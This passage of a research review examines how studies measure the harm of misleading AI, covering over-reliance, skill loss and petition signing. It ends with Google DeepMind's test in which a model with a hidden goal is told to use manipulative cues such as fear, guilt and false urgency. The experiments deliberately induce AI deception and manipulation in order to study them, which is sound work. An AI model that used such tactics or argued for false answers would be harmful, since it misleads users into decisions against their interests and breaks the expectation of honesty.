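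Persuasion that wears off can still affect a one-time decision, such as a vote, if the decision is made soon enough. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation shifted support for a basic income by 21 percentage points when the researchers treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. If people had such a conversation the evening before a real referendum, it could change the result even though most of the effect would be gone by the following year. Similarly, people in the charity experiment didn't get their first donation back when the persuasion wore off.

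Giving a dose of medicine can be just as irreversible. A father who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give his daughter may act on the answer within minutes. If the answer is too high and he reads the correct amount on the box the next morning, a later test would show no lasting false belief, even though his daughter had already taken an overdose.

Statements to police are more complicated because police use them more than once. According to Dando and Adam, officers in England and Wales use a witness's first brief account to secure evidence, identify offenders and judge who is at risk. A witness who describes a car that never existed could send them looking for it while the robbers escape, and the written statement stays on file even if the witness later remembers correctly. The relevant figure from the robbery study for that first account is the same-day gap of 1.28 false memories.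 For a full interview a week later, it is 0.82. Neither figure is much help for a trial the following year.

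## Later decisions: an assistant that is always wrong, and help that is withdrawn

A chatbot can leave people with false memories, but its answers can also change how they make their next decision. People may trust an assistant less after catching it in a mistake, or do worse without it after getting used to good help. To detect either effect, researchers have to measure a later decision as well as the first one.

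Jones and colleagues built four experiments around a later decision. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

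The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four rounds, a "helpful" assistant was always right, a "mixed" one was right half the time, and an "unhelpful" one was always wrong. Each agreed with the participant in two of the four rounds, so people couldn't judge an assistant by how often it took their side. In the fifth round, every assistant argued against the participant's own answer, and the share of people who switched shows how much they still relied on it.

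Some participants learned the correct answer after every round, and others never did.

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer, fifth round | Feedback | Switched: helpful | Switched: mixed | Switched: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |

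People who got feedback relied less on an assistant that had misled them, but without feedback, four false answers in a row made no detectable difference. The unhelpful assistant's lead in the last row could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments ran at different times, but in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback and found the same pattern.

A switch doesn't mean the same thing in every row. In Experiment 1, the assistant was right in the fifth round for about half the participants. Although 79% of people switched, accuracy on that question only fell from 51% to 47%. In Experiment 3, the researchers chose a question that each person had answered correctly and confidently, so every switch was a mistake and the figures are rates of over-reliance.

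That makes 67% the most worrying figure in the table. Feedback made people less likely to rely on an assistant with a bad record, but more likely to accept a single false answer from one with a good record. The simple average of the two assistants is 44% with feedback and 43% without, so reporting only average over-reliance would suggest that feedback did nothing. The video assistant that began giving false answers after two honest rounds had a similar advantage from its earlier record.

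In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, people without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Rejecting a false answer didn't make them warier of the next one, though. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

Outside experiments, people probably rarely get feedback this prompt and clear. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career move may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice caused it.

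### Hints and human advisers

Experiment 3 also tested a static hint, a single line that gave an answer without arguing for it. With feedback, 25% of people switched after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints 17%, so arguing for the answer made a difference.

Jones and colleagues also predicted that the assistant's record would matter more in conversation than with hints, because conversation gives people more to judge it by. Whether their results support this depends partly on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. With feedback, a good record raised the share who switched by 46 percentage points in conversation and by 19 points with hints. But their test compared odds, which a good record multiplied by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints, and the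 difference between those ratios was not significant. They also compared changes in confidence, measured in points. A good record added 37 points in conversation and 18 with hints, and that difference was just significant (p = .049).

In Experiment 4, other participants advised some people, GPT-5 advised the rest, and everyone got feedback. Across all five rounds, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also increased the AI's persuasiveness more than that of human advisers. In the fifth round, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right in all four earlier rounds, but only 55% if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and that difference could be due to chance.

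The experiment doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a physics teacher, because the advisers were ordinary people who argued against their own first answer almost half the time. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's.

In the first round, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. An unplanned comparison suggests that a good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%, but the increase was no longer significant with a different first-round baseline. So people seem to trust an AI a lot at first and lose that trust when they learn of its mistakes. Experiments on first encounters with a chatbot may be less artificial than they look.

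### Two measures of the same change of mind

In Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues planned to test every hypothesis on two measures, the share of people persuaded and the change in people's confidence. One hypothesis was that the helpful assistant would persuade people more than the mixed one. The helpful assistant persuaded 95% of people and the mixed one 80%, but the difference was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .086). The helpful assistant also moved people's confidence by 48 points, compared with 30 for the mixed one, and this difference was significant (p = .026). Whether the results support the hypothesis therefore depends on which measure is used.

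The confidence scale ran from −100 (certain of one's own answer) to +100 (certain of the assistant's). The researchers halved each change so that the largest possible change was 100 points.

| Person | Ends at | Change in confidence | Persuaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −5 | 7.5 | No |
| Ben | +5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Cleo | +95 | 57.5 | Yes |

The binary measure groups Ben with Cleo, although he is much closer to Ana. It loses the most information when nearly everyone falls on one side of the line, as they did here. Only about two of the 40 people with the helpful assistant and about nine of the 44 with the mixed one held out. The other 73 count as identical, however much their confidence changed.

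If changes in confidence followed a bell curve and a good record shifted the whole curve slightly, a study using a binary measure that split people into equal halves would need about 1.6 times as many participants to detect the shift as one using the size of each change. With 87% of people on one side, it would need about two and a half times as many. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

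A binary measure can reach significance when a continuous one doesn't. In the same experiment, the 61% switching rate with the unhelpful assistant was significantly above chance (p = .007), but the 19-point shift in confidence was not significantly above zero (p = .086). The chance level allows for people who would have switched anyway. The researchers set it at (1 − c)/2, where c is a person's confidence in their first answer, so someone completely unsure has a 50% chance of switching and someone certain has none. The average was 40%.

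The evidence from the confidence scores was at least as strong as the evidence from the binary result, with an estimated shift of 2.84 times its standard error compared with 2.68. The results disagreed more because of the test than because of the measure. The statistical model treated the standard error of the shift in confidence scores as very poorly known, so the shift had to be larger relative to that error to count as significant.

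In both cases the two measures point in the same direction, so it would be wrong to conclude that a good record affects people's confidence but not their choices. Reporting only the test that worked would also be wrong, because two tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm can have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues reported both. The share of people persuaded is closer to the harm when someone must decide on the spot. When someone will act on a belief later, or a friend may try to correct it, it matters whether they ended up like Ben or like Cleo.

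### Distrusting the assistant and following it anyway

After the fifth round, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. In Experiment 1, the unhelpful assistant averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one. Yet 61% of the people who rated the unhelpful assistant had just taken its advice.

Some of this gap may come from timing, because people learned whether the fifth answer was right before they gave their ratings. They also knew very little about the fifth question, so even a distrusted adviser may have seemed better than a guess. But the same gap appeared in Experiment 2, where people got no feedback. They rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), yet followed the two equally.

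Here the ratings differed between the assistants, but the measured behaviour did not. Researchers often worry about the opposite case, in which an effect appears in behaviour but not in questionnaires. Someone who relied on the ratings would conclude that people had noticed the problem and could protect themselves, and would underestimate the harm.

People were also poor at judging why the assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, they thought honest errors and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations for the unhelpful assistant's behavior. Self-rated expertise was also a poor guide to who was at risk. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but were no harder to talk out of them.

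### Four weeks of help with fake news

An AI that corrects false beliefs is one possible remedy for misleading outputs. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. The researchers had removed the items their AI got wrong, so its verdicts on the rest should have been reliable.

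Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one, they judged four items alone, judged them again after discussing them with the AI, and then judged new items without it. Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

The loss came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy fell by 12.9 points per two-week step, compared with 1.5 points for real items. Discernment therefore fell by 14.4 points per step, about twice the fall in overall accuracy. People hadn't just become more willing to call everything real, because that would have raised their accuracy on real items.

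Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of dependence on the AI, though they also mention fatigue, and the study's design can't distinguish between the two.

Tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session does not fully explain the result, since people would have been tired in week 0 too. But they may have grown more bored with each session. The last two sessions were also slightly longer, because the final test included two old items and the four new ones.

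Accuracy may also have fallen because the items were harder. The researchers divided only 49 items among the parts of the study, and each person judged just two new fakes at the end of a session. If the fakes in the last test happened to be more convincing, accuracy would have fallen even if nobody's ability had changed. That would also explain why accuracy fell only on fakes.

The tests at the start of each session offer a partial check, because a loss of skill should also have shown there, before any fatigue set in. Accuracy on those tests was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues take the smaller drop as evidence that people partly recovered between sessions. But the two drops differ by only 8.5 points. If the estimates are treated as independent, the interval for that difference runs from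 about −4 to 21 points, so the results are compatible with both full recovery and no recovery.

A group that judged the same items on the same schedule without AI would have controlled for both boredom and item difficulty. Trattner (2026) makes the same criticism in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* and adds that scores on different sets of items can't show a loss of skill unless researchers first match the sets for difficulty.

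Self-reports were again more positive than the measured results. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as having begun sceptical and come to feel that the AI was teaching them. The measured decline is an average over all participants, so it doesn't prove that these 18 got worse, but the group as a whole showed no sign of improvement.

### Withdrawing the help, with a comparison group

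Trattner separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after using the AI − later unaided accuracy after some other activity

tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI now − accuracy without it now

The second is the drop in performance when the AI is unavailable, which is not a loss of skill, despite its name. Someone who scores 60% alone and 81% with an AI does 21 points worse without it, even if their own ability hasn't changed since they first used it.

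The transfer effect of practising with an AI depends on what it is compared with. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% if they practised checking claims with an AI, 70% if they practised without one, and 60% if they didn't practise. The same 70% score after practising with an AI therefore gives a transfer effect of zero compared with unaided practice and 10 percentage points compared with no practice.

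In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems or reading questions. Some participants could use GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three questions. Everyone got the same last three questions, so their difficulty can't explain a difference between the groups. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the control group had worked without AI throughout.

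| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. When the researchers instead screened everyone before the AI was available, the gap fell from 17 points to 6.

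The solve rate also combines ability with willingness to try, since nobody lost money by skipping a problem. In the improved experiment, people who had used the AI then solved 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% in the control group. This comparison leaves out skipped problems, and the people who skipped them may have been the ones who found them hardest.

These results show that people learned or persisted less with an AI than they would have by working alone, not that anyone became worse at fractions than before the experiment. Liu and colleagues also tested people within minutes, so the effect may have been brief. The tasks involved correct answers to school exercises, which is quite different from judging whether a chatbot is misleading you.

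Other evidence is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 improved students' results by 48% during maths practice, but those who had used it did 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. Trattner cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no loss after the AI was removed, and another in which explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative improved people's unaided performance.

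*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that help from an AI gave no reliable advantage once it ended. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). This doesn't prove that the help caused the poor results, since weaker participants may have relied on the AI more, but ranking users by their assisted scores could be misleading about who can do well alone. People who had used the AI also rated their success in the unaided round more highly than the control group did.

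### Three countries, one week later

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether AI fact-checking teaches people anything. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. They then received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot, or no correction. The chatbot asked questions about the picture, the caption and the source before it gave a verdict, because the researchers hoped people would learn to do the same.

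About a week later, roughly 2,100 of the participants judged more items before receiving any further help. The control group took the same tests, so boredom and harder items should have affected every group alike. But the control group had not practised checking claims, which made it easier to outperform than the comparison group in the fraction experiments.

Immediately after the corrections, the chatbot group scored 3.27 for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.21 for the control group. The difference was small but statistically significant. Links and written explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. All three kinds of correction made people less willing to share the false claims, and by similar amounts, so the chatbot seemed to do better than the other two only when the outcome was accuracy.

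Over the following week, the chatbot group's accuracy fell by 0.10 points relative to the control group (p = .090). The groups given links or explanations barely changed. Jaidka and colleagues argue that the more interactive a correction is, the more its effect fades. However, only the chatbot had produced a detectable gain, so the other groups had little gain that could fade.

Subtracting the later fall from the first gain leaves the chatbot group about 0.04 points below the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gain had apparently disappeared, but the pooled results don't show that people ended up worse off than if they had never used the chatbot.

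The results for individual countries are harder to interpret. In India, the relative decline was 0.16 points when the researchers compared the follow-up with each person's average score in the first session, and 0.53 when they compared it with the last false item alone. Only the larger figure was significant, but its baseline is a single answer per person, so it deserves less weight. The decline in India affected new claims as much as repeated ones, as one would expect if people had become worse at checking. In Singapore, it affected only repeated claims, and in the United States there was no consistent decline.

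### What one session gets wrong

How well people's response to one misleading answer predicts their response to later ones depends on whether they find out the truth. If they don't, the first response predicts the next reasonably well, and the harm repeats. If they do, the first response overstates how much a consistently bad assistant will mislead them later. In the Experiment 3 conversations with feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of those it disagreed with in the first round and 42% in the fourth, although that trend was not statistically significant. The response to a first answer may also understate the harm a usually reliable assistant can do with a rare mistake.

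If an assistant helps people, measuring their performance while it is available overestimates how well they can do alone. This matters more the more often they have to decide without it. The break-even formula for explanations also applies here. If g is the gain in accuracy when the AI is available and l is the loss when it isn't, the AI improves overall accuracy only if it is available for more than a fraction l / (g + l) of decisions.

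If the gain is 21 points, as Rani and colleagues measured, and the loss is 15 points, the AI would have to be available for 42% of decisions for the gain to offset the loss. With a loss of 7 points, as in the tests at the start of each session, 25% would be enough. If the decline came from harder items, the true loss may be zero, in which case the AI would be worth having however rarely people could use it.

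## Petitions and donations: changed attitudes against changed actions

Answering a researcher's question takes little effort and changes nothing outside the study. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recorded choices that had consequences, including signing real petitions and donating to charity. They also asked what people thought of the petitions, which makes it possible to test whether a change in attitude is a good proxy for a change in action.

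The researchers told the AI to persuade people, not to deceive them, although it had to hide that it was trying to persuade. Signing a petition can't be a mistake of fact, as a diagnosis can, and many of the people who signed were presumably glad they had. The experiments therefore test an assumption behind many studies of the harm done by misleading outputs, that whatever changes beliefs or attitudes most will also change actions most, rather than measuring the harm itself.

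### From conversation to signature

The researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Participants rated their support for a petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. The petitions covered subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI argued for the petition with most participants, while a control group of about a fifth of them discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone then rated the petition and the organisation again.

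People who said they wanted to sign could go on to a petition page, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click a button. They could give up at any point, and only those who finished counted as having signed. This excluded anyone who said yes just to please the researchers and then stopped.

In 2025, participants could also donate part of a bonus payment and earn money for the organisation by clicking repeatedly on the screen. In both experiments they could direct money to the organisation or to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The table shows how people who heard the case for the petition differed from the control group.

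| Outcome | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's organisation for the charity money | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) | – |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 | – |

The clicking result is the weakest, since it stops being significant without the petition on child poverty.

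In 2026, the AI raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings differ.) Its effect on signing was much larger, at 19.7 percentage points. That is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Measuring only attitudes would have greatly underestimated the AI's influence.

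### Comparing the conversations

An attitude measure that underestimates every effect could still be useful for comparing chatbots. If the chatbots that change attitudes most also get the most signatures, a researcher can identify the most influential one by measuring attitudes.

To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the different versions of the conversation. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions because it gave each of five AI models three kinds of instructions. One kind told the AI to give information about the issue, another told it to give information about the organisation, and the third was drawn at random from a pool of 200 persuasion prompts. For each version, the researchers estimated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 2026 experiment compared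 eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

These correlations don't show whether the people whose attitudes changed were the ones who signed. Everyone who signed might have become more favourable earlier in the conversation. But if a second chatbot changes attitudes twice as much as the first and gets no more signatures, attitude change is still a poor guide to which chatbot has more influence on what people do.

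Information about the issue is the clearest example of a mismatch between attitudes and actions. In 2025, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In 2026, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for winning signatures.

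| Strategy in 2026 | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the AI choosing among them | +23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Moving from shared values to explicit pledges | +20.6 |
| Information about the issue | +16.2 |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. According to the paper's abstract, all eight strategies outperformed the best strategy for attitudes, but that strategy was one of the eight.

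### How much the missing correlation proves

Although thousands of people took part, each correlation is calculated from very few data points. With 15 versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies it runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 versions would detect it only about half the time, and one with eight strategies would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

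Random error in the estimates makes a real link even harder to see. Each version in 2025 had only about 430 participants, so its signing rate could easily be off by two percentage points in either direction. If the true effects on signing varied by about as much as this error, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as roughly 0.5. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) recommends removing this kind of noise before judging a proxy and says that the best proxy depends on the size of the new experiment. In a small study, a precise measure that is loosely related to the harm may be more useful than a direct but very noisy one.

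The 2026 strategies also differed little in their effects on signing. The differences were statistically significant (p = .002), but the best strategy was only 7.5 percentage points ahead of the worst. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. When every strategy works about equally well, there is little variation for attitudes to predict, and picking the wrong strategy has little effect on signing.

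The low correlation in 2026 also depends heavily on the information strategy, which did better than average on attitudes and worse than average on signing. Without it, the correlation among the other seven strategies must be higher than 0.18, though seven points would prove little.

The data therefore leave open whether the two effects are linked. Hackenburg and colleagues are careful about this in places, writing that they found no evidence of a correlation, but in one heading they write that changes in attitudes and behaviour "are uncorrelated".

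The researchers have other evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation, and versions that taught people more also changed attitudes more. The correlation was 0.87 across 15 versions in 2025 and 0.85 across eight in 2026, so even these small numbers of versions were enough to reveal a very strong relationship. Learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Noise in the signing estimates could hide a moderate link, but probably not one as strong as the link with attitudes. The researchers planned the 2026 analyses in advance, after exploring the 2025 data.

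### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who did. They connect this to the distinction political scientists make between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

Suppose a woman rates a petition to protect trees at 7 out of 7 but hasn't signed it. After talking to the AI, she still rates it at 7, but she signs. A neighbour's rating rises from 2 to 4, and he doesn't sign. The attitude measure records only his change, and the signature count records only hers. A chatbot that is good at persuading opponents and another that is good at getting supporters to act could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

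The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings had too little room to rise and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. But the comparison of supporters with non-supporters was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

Mobilisation matters for misleading outputs because many people already half believe something false. If a man is convinced that his blood pressure pills are poisoning him, a chatbot that agrees may not change his belief but may get him to throw the pills away. A study that measured only changes in belief would record no effect on him, and one that recruited only undecided people would leave him out.

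### Evidence from other kinds of messages

Research on persuasive messages in general gives more support to using attitudes as a proxy for behaviour. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results from 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. This main conclusion is closer to the opposite of the point for which Hackenburg and colleagues cite the paper, among other research, which is that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond.

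The two results may still be compatible. Many of the strategies in the 2026 petition experiment were designed to get people to act, for example by helping them plan when to sign. There is no obvious reason why planning when to sign a petition would make someone like it more. Attitudes may be a better guide to actions when all the messages compared work by giving people reasons.

Large trials of vaccination messages show that even changes in people's intentions can wrongly predict changes in their actions. In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021) sent text reminders to patients of a Californian health system. Telling patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccinations by 1.1 percentage points over other reminders, while a link to an informative video made no detectable difference. In online experiments with the same messages, the video raised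 people's intention to get vaccinated, but the "claim your dose" wording did not.

This may be partly because the online participants had to watch the video, whereas fewer than 21% of the patients chose to. The reversal may therefore reflect a difference in attention as much as the gap between intending and acting. In a later trial, reported in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) put the information in the text message itself. Online, messages that corrected misconceptions about COVID-19 boosters raised intentions by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Among patients, they did not detectably increase vaccinations more than a simple reminder did.

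Evidence about AI is mixed too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI beat professional fundraisers on both kinds of measure. It changed political attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than they did, and in a separate experiment it raised 14.7 pence more for charity from each £1 bonus. Rankings by the two measures are more likely to agree when one persuader is far ahead of the other, as here, than when eight strategies do about equally well.

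On the other hand, Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but donated no differently after talking to either, or after getting no advice. Advisers who talked some people into giving and others out of it could have produced the same average. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes another experiment in which tailoring messages to people's personalities affected how persuasive they found the messages more consistently than what they would pay or donate. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues similarly found that misleading chatbots raised belief but had little effect on what people would post.

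### Paid attention and easy actions

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they paid people to talk to the AI and that such conversations may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. This is a good reason not to expect the same rise in signatures from a chatbot on the open internet. It matters less when comparing strategies, unless some of them also make people more likely to start or continue a conversation.

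Signing a petition is also easy, and the researchers say their findings may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. A short conversation may persuade a supporter to fill in a form but not persuade someone to turn down an operation. People may need stronger reasons to take a demanding action, in which case their beliefs would predict it better, or they may face more practical obstacles, in which case their beliefs would predict it less well. The vaccination trials fit the second possibility, but they tested accurate information sent by text message. Google DeepMind's manipulation test, in which people committed money to financial and health choices, is closer to the harms of misleading AI.

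### Ranking dangers by belief alone

Information is the strategy most relevant to misleading outputs, because the information can be false. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that techniques that made AI more persuasive on political attitudes also made it less accurate. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change, and that people mostly could not tell them apart.

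A researcher who measured only attitudes would therefore probably rank a chatbot that floods people with dubious facts as the most dangerous. But in the 2026 petition experiment, the information strategy increased signing the least, though still by 16.2 percentage points. A belief measure may correctly detect a danger but rank it wrongly against others.

Measuring only beliefs can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Suppose one safeguard removes false claims and another stops a chatbot from pressing people to commit to a plan. Removing false claims might cut the average shift in belief from 12 points to 4, while the ban on pressing for commitments cuts it only to 11. If most of the people who act already believed the claim, the ban could still prevent more harmful decisions than removing false claims would. Researchers can test this by giving people a real or realistic choice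 at the end of the experiment and reporting results separately for those who believed the claim from the start.

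## Google DeepMind's manipulation test: the model's conduct, belief and costly choices

The petition experiments compared what people thought with what they did. A Google DeepMind test measured both, and also counted how often the AI tried to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The company used the same methods to produce the manipulation results in the model card, a summary it published with the model. Telling the AI to manipulate people made it use far more manipulative tactics, but often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did.

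### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception (deliberately causing false beliefs) as one kind of manipulation. A chatbot that misleads someone by accident is therefore not manipulating them.

Process harm is the harm done by the attempt to manipulate someone itself, because it undermines their freedom to think a decision through. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. Suppose a chatbot tells a mother that only a selfish parent would go without life insurance. The chatbot has done process harm even if she ignores it, and it has also done outcome harm if she buys a policy she can't afford.

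To measure process harm, the researchers used a language model to search the AI's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an outside group, raising doubts about other sources of information, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The measure is the share of replies with at least one cue. It could miss many misleading answers, because a reply can contain an invented statistic, or omit the best opposing argument, without containing any of these cues.

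To measure outcome harm, the researchers counted people who changed their beliefs or agreed to take an action. They call this count "persuasive efficacy" because it also includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. The count doesn't show whether the change was bad for anyone.

### Two chatbots and a set of cards

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health product. For policy, they rated their support for a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. For finance, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a risky one. For health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other.

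The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- One group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Another group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive people.
- The control group read cards with short arguments.

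The cards were also one-sided. In the finance experiments, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The results therefore show how much effect a chatbot has beyond that of one-sided cards, and nobody measured how people would have answered without seeing either.

Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. If someone began neutral or on the side that the AI or the cards supported, the researchers checked whether the belief had strengthened, which meant moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A move from 90 to 95 counts, but a move from 60 to 79 doesn't. If someone began on the other side, the researchers checked whether the belief had crossed the midpoint.

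Participants could then make one commitment in principle and one that involved money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus. In finance, they could ask to consult a financial adviser and invest an extra £1. In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement.

### Reading an odds ratio

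Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. In finance, among people who talked to the AI told to manipulate, belief strengthened for 316 and did not for 328, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. Among people who read the cards, belief strengthened for 99 and did not for 489, so the odds were 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, which is 4.76.

The shares of people whose belief strengthened were 49% and 17%, so the AI strengthened belief in about three times as many people, not nearly five times as many. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in shares when an outcome is common, as most of these outcomes were.

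The table gives the shares, calculated from the paper's counts. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%† | 56%† |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%† | 49%† |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%† | 40%† |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
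| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%† | 49%† |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%† | 65%† |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60%† | 62%† |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%† | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%† |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI's apparent influence on actions depends on the subject and the action. On policy, it led to more signatures than the cards did, but not detectably more donations. On finance, it led more people to invest, but not detectably more to ask for an adviser. On health, neither version of the AI affected either action, although the version told to manipulate changed more people's preferences than the cards did.

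### More manipulation with similar results

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal. Each conversation included at least five replies. If cues were scattered at random, about 84% of people talking to the first AI would have seen at least one cue within five replies, compared with 37% of those talking to the second. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed detectably between the two groups.

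Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more manipulative cues don't necessarily make an AI more successful at manipulation. The policy results support this but don't rule out a moderate effect. The AI told to manipulate flipped about 3 percentage points more beliefs, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points fewer to nearly 10 points more.

The two AIs did differ on three other outcomes. The AI told to manipulate strengthened more beliefs in finance, and it strengthened more and flipped more in health. Nobody counted cues in those two subjects, so the clearest evidence that conduct doesn't reliably predict outcomes comes from the one subject where the instruction to manipulate made no difference to outcomes. Cues might predict outcomes better in finance or health.

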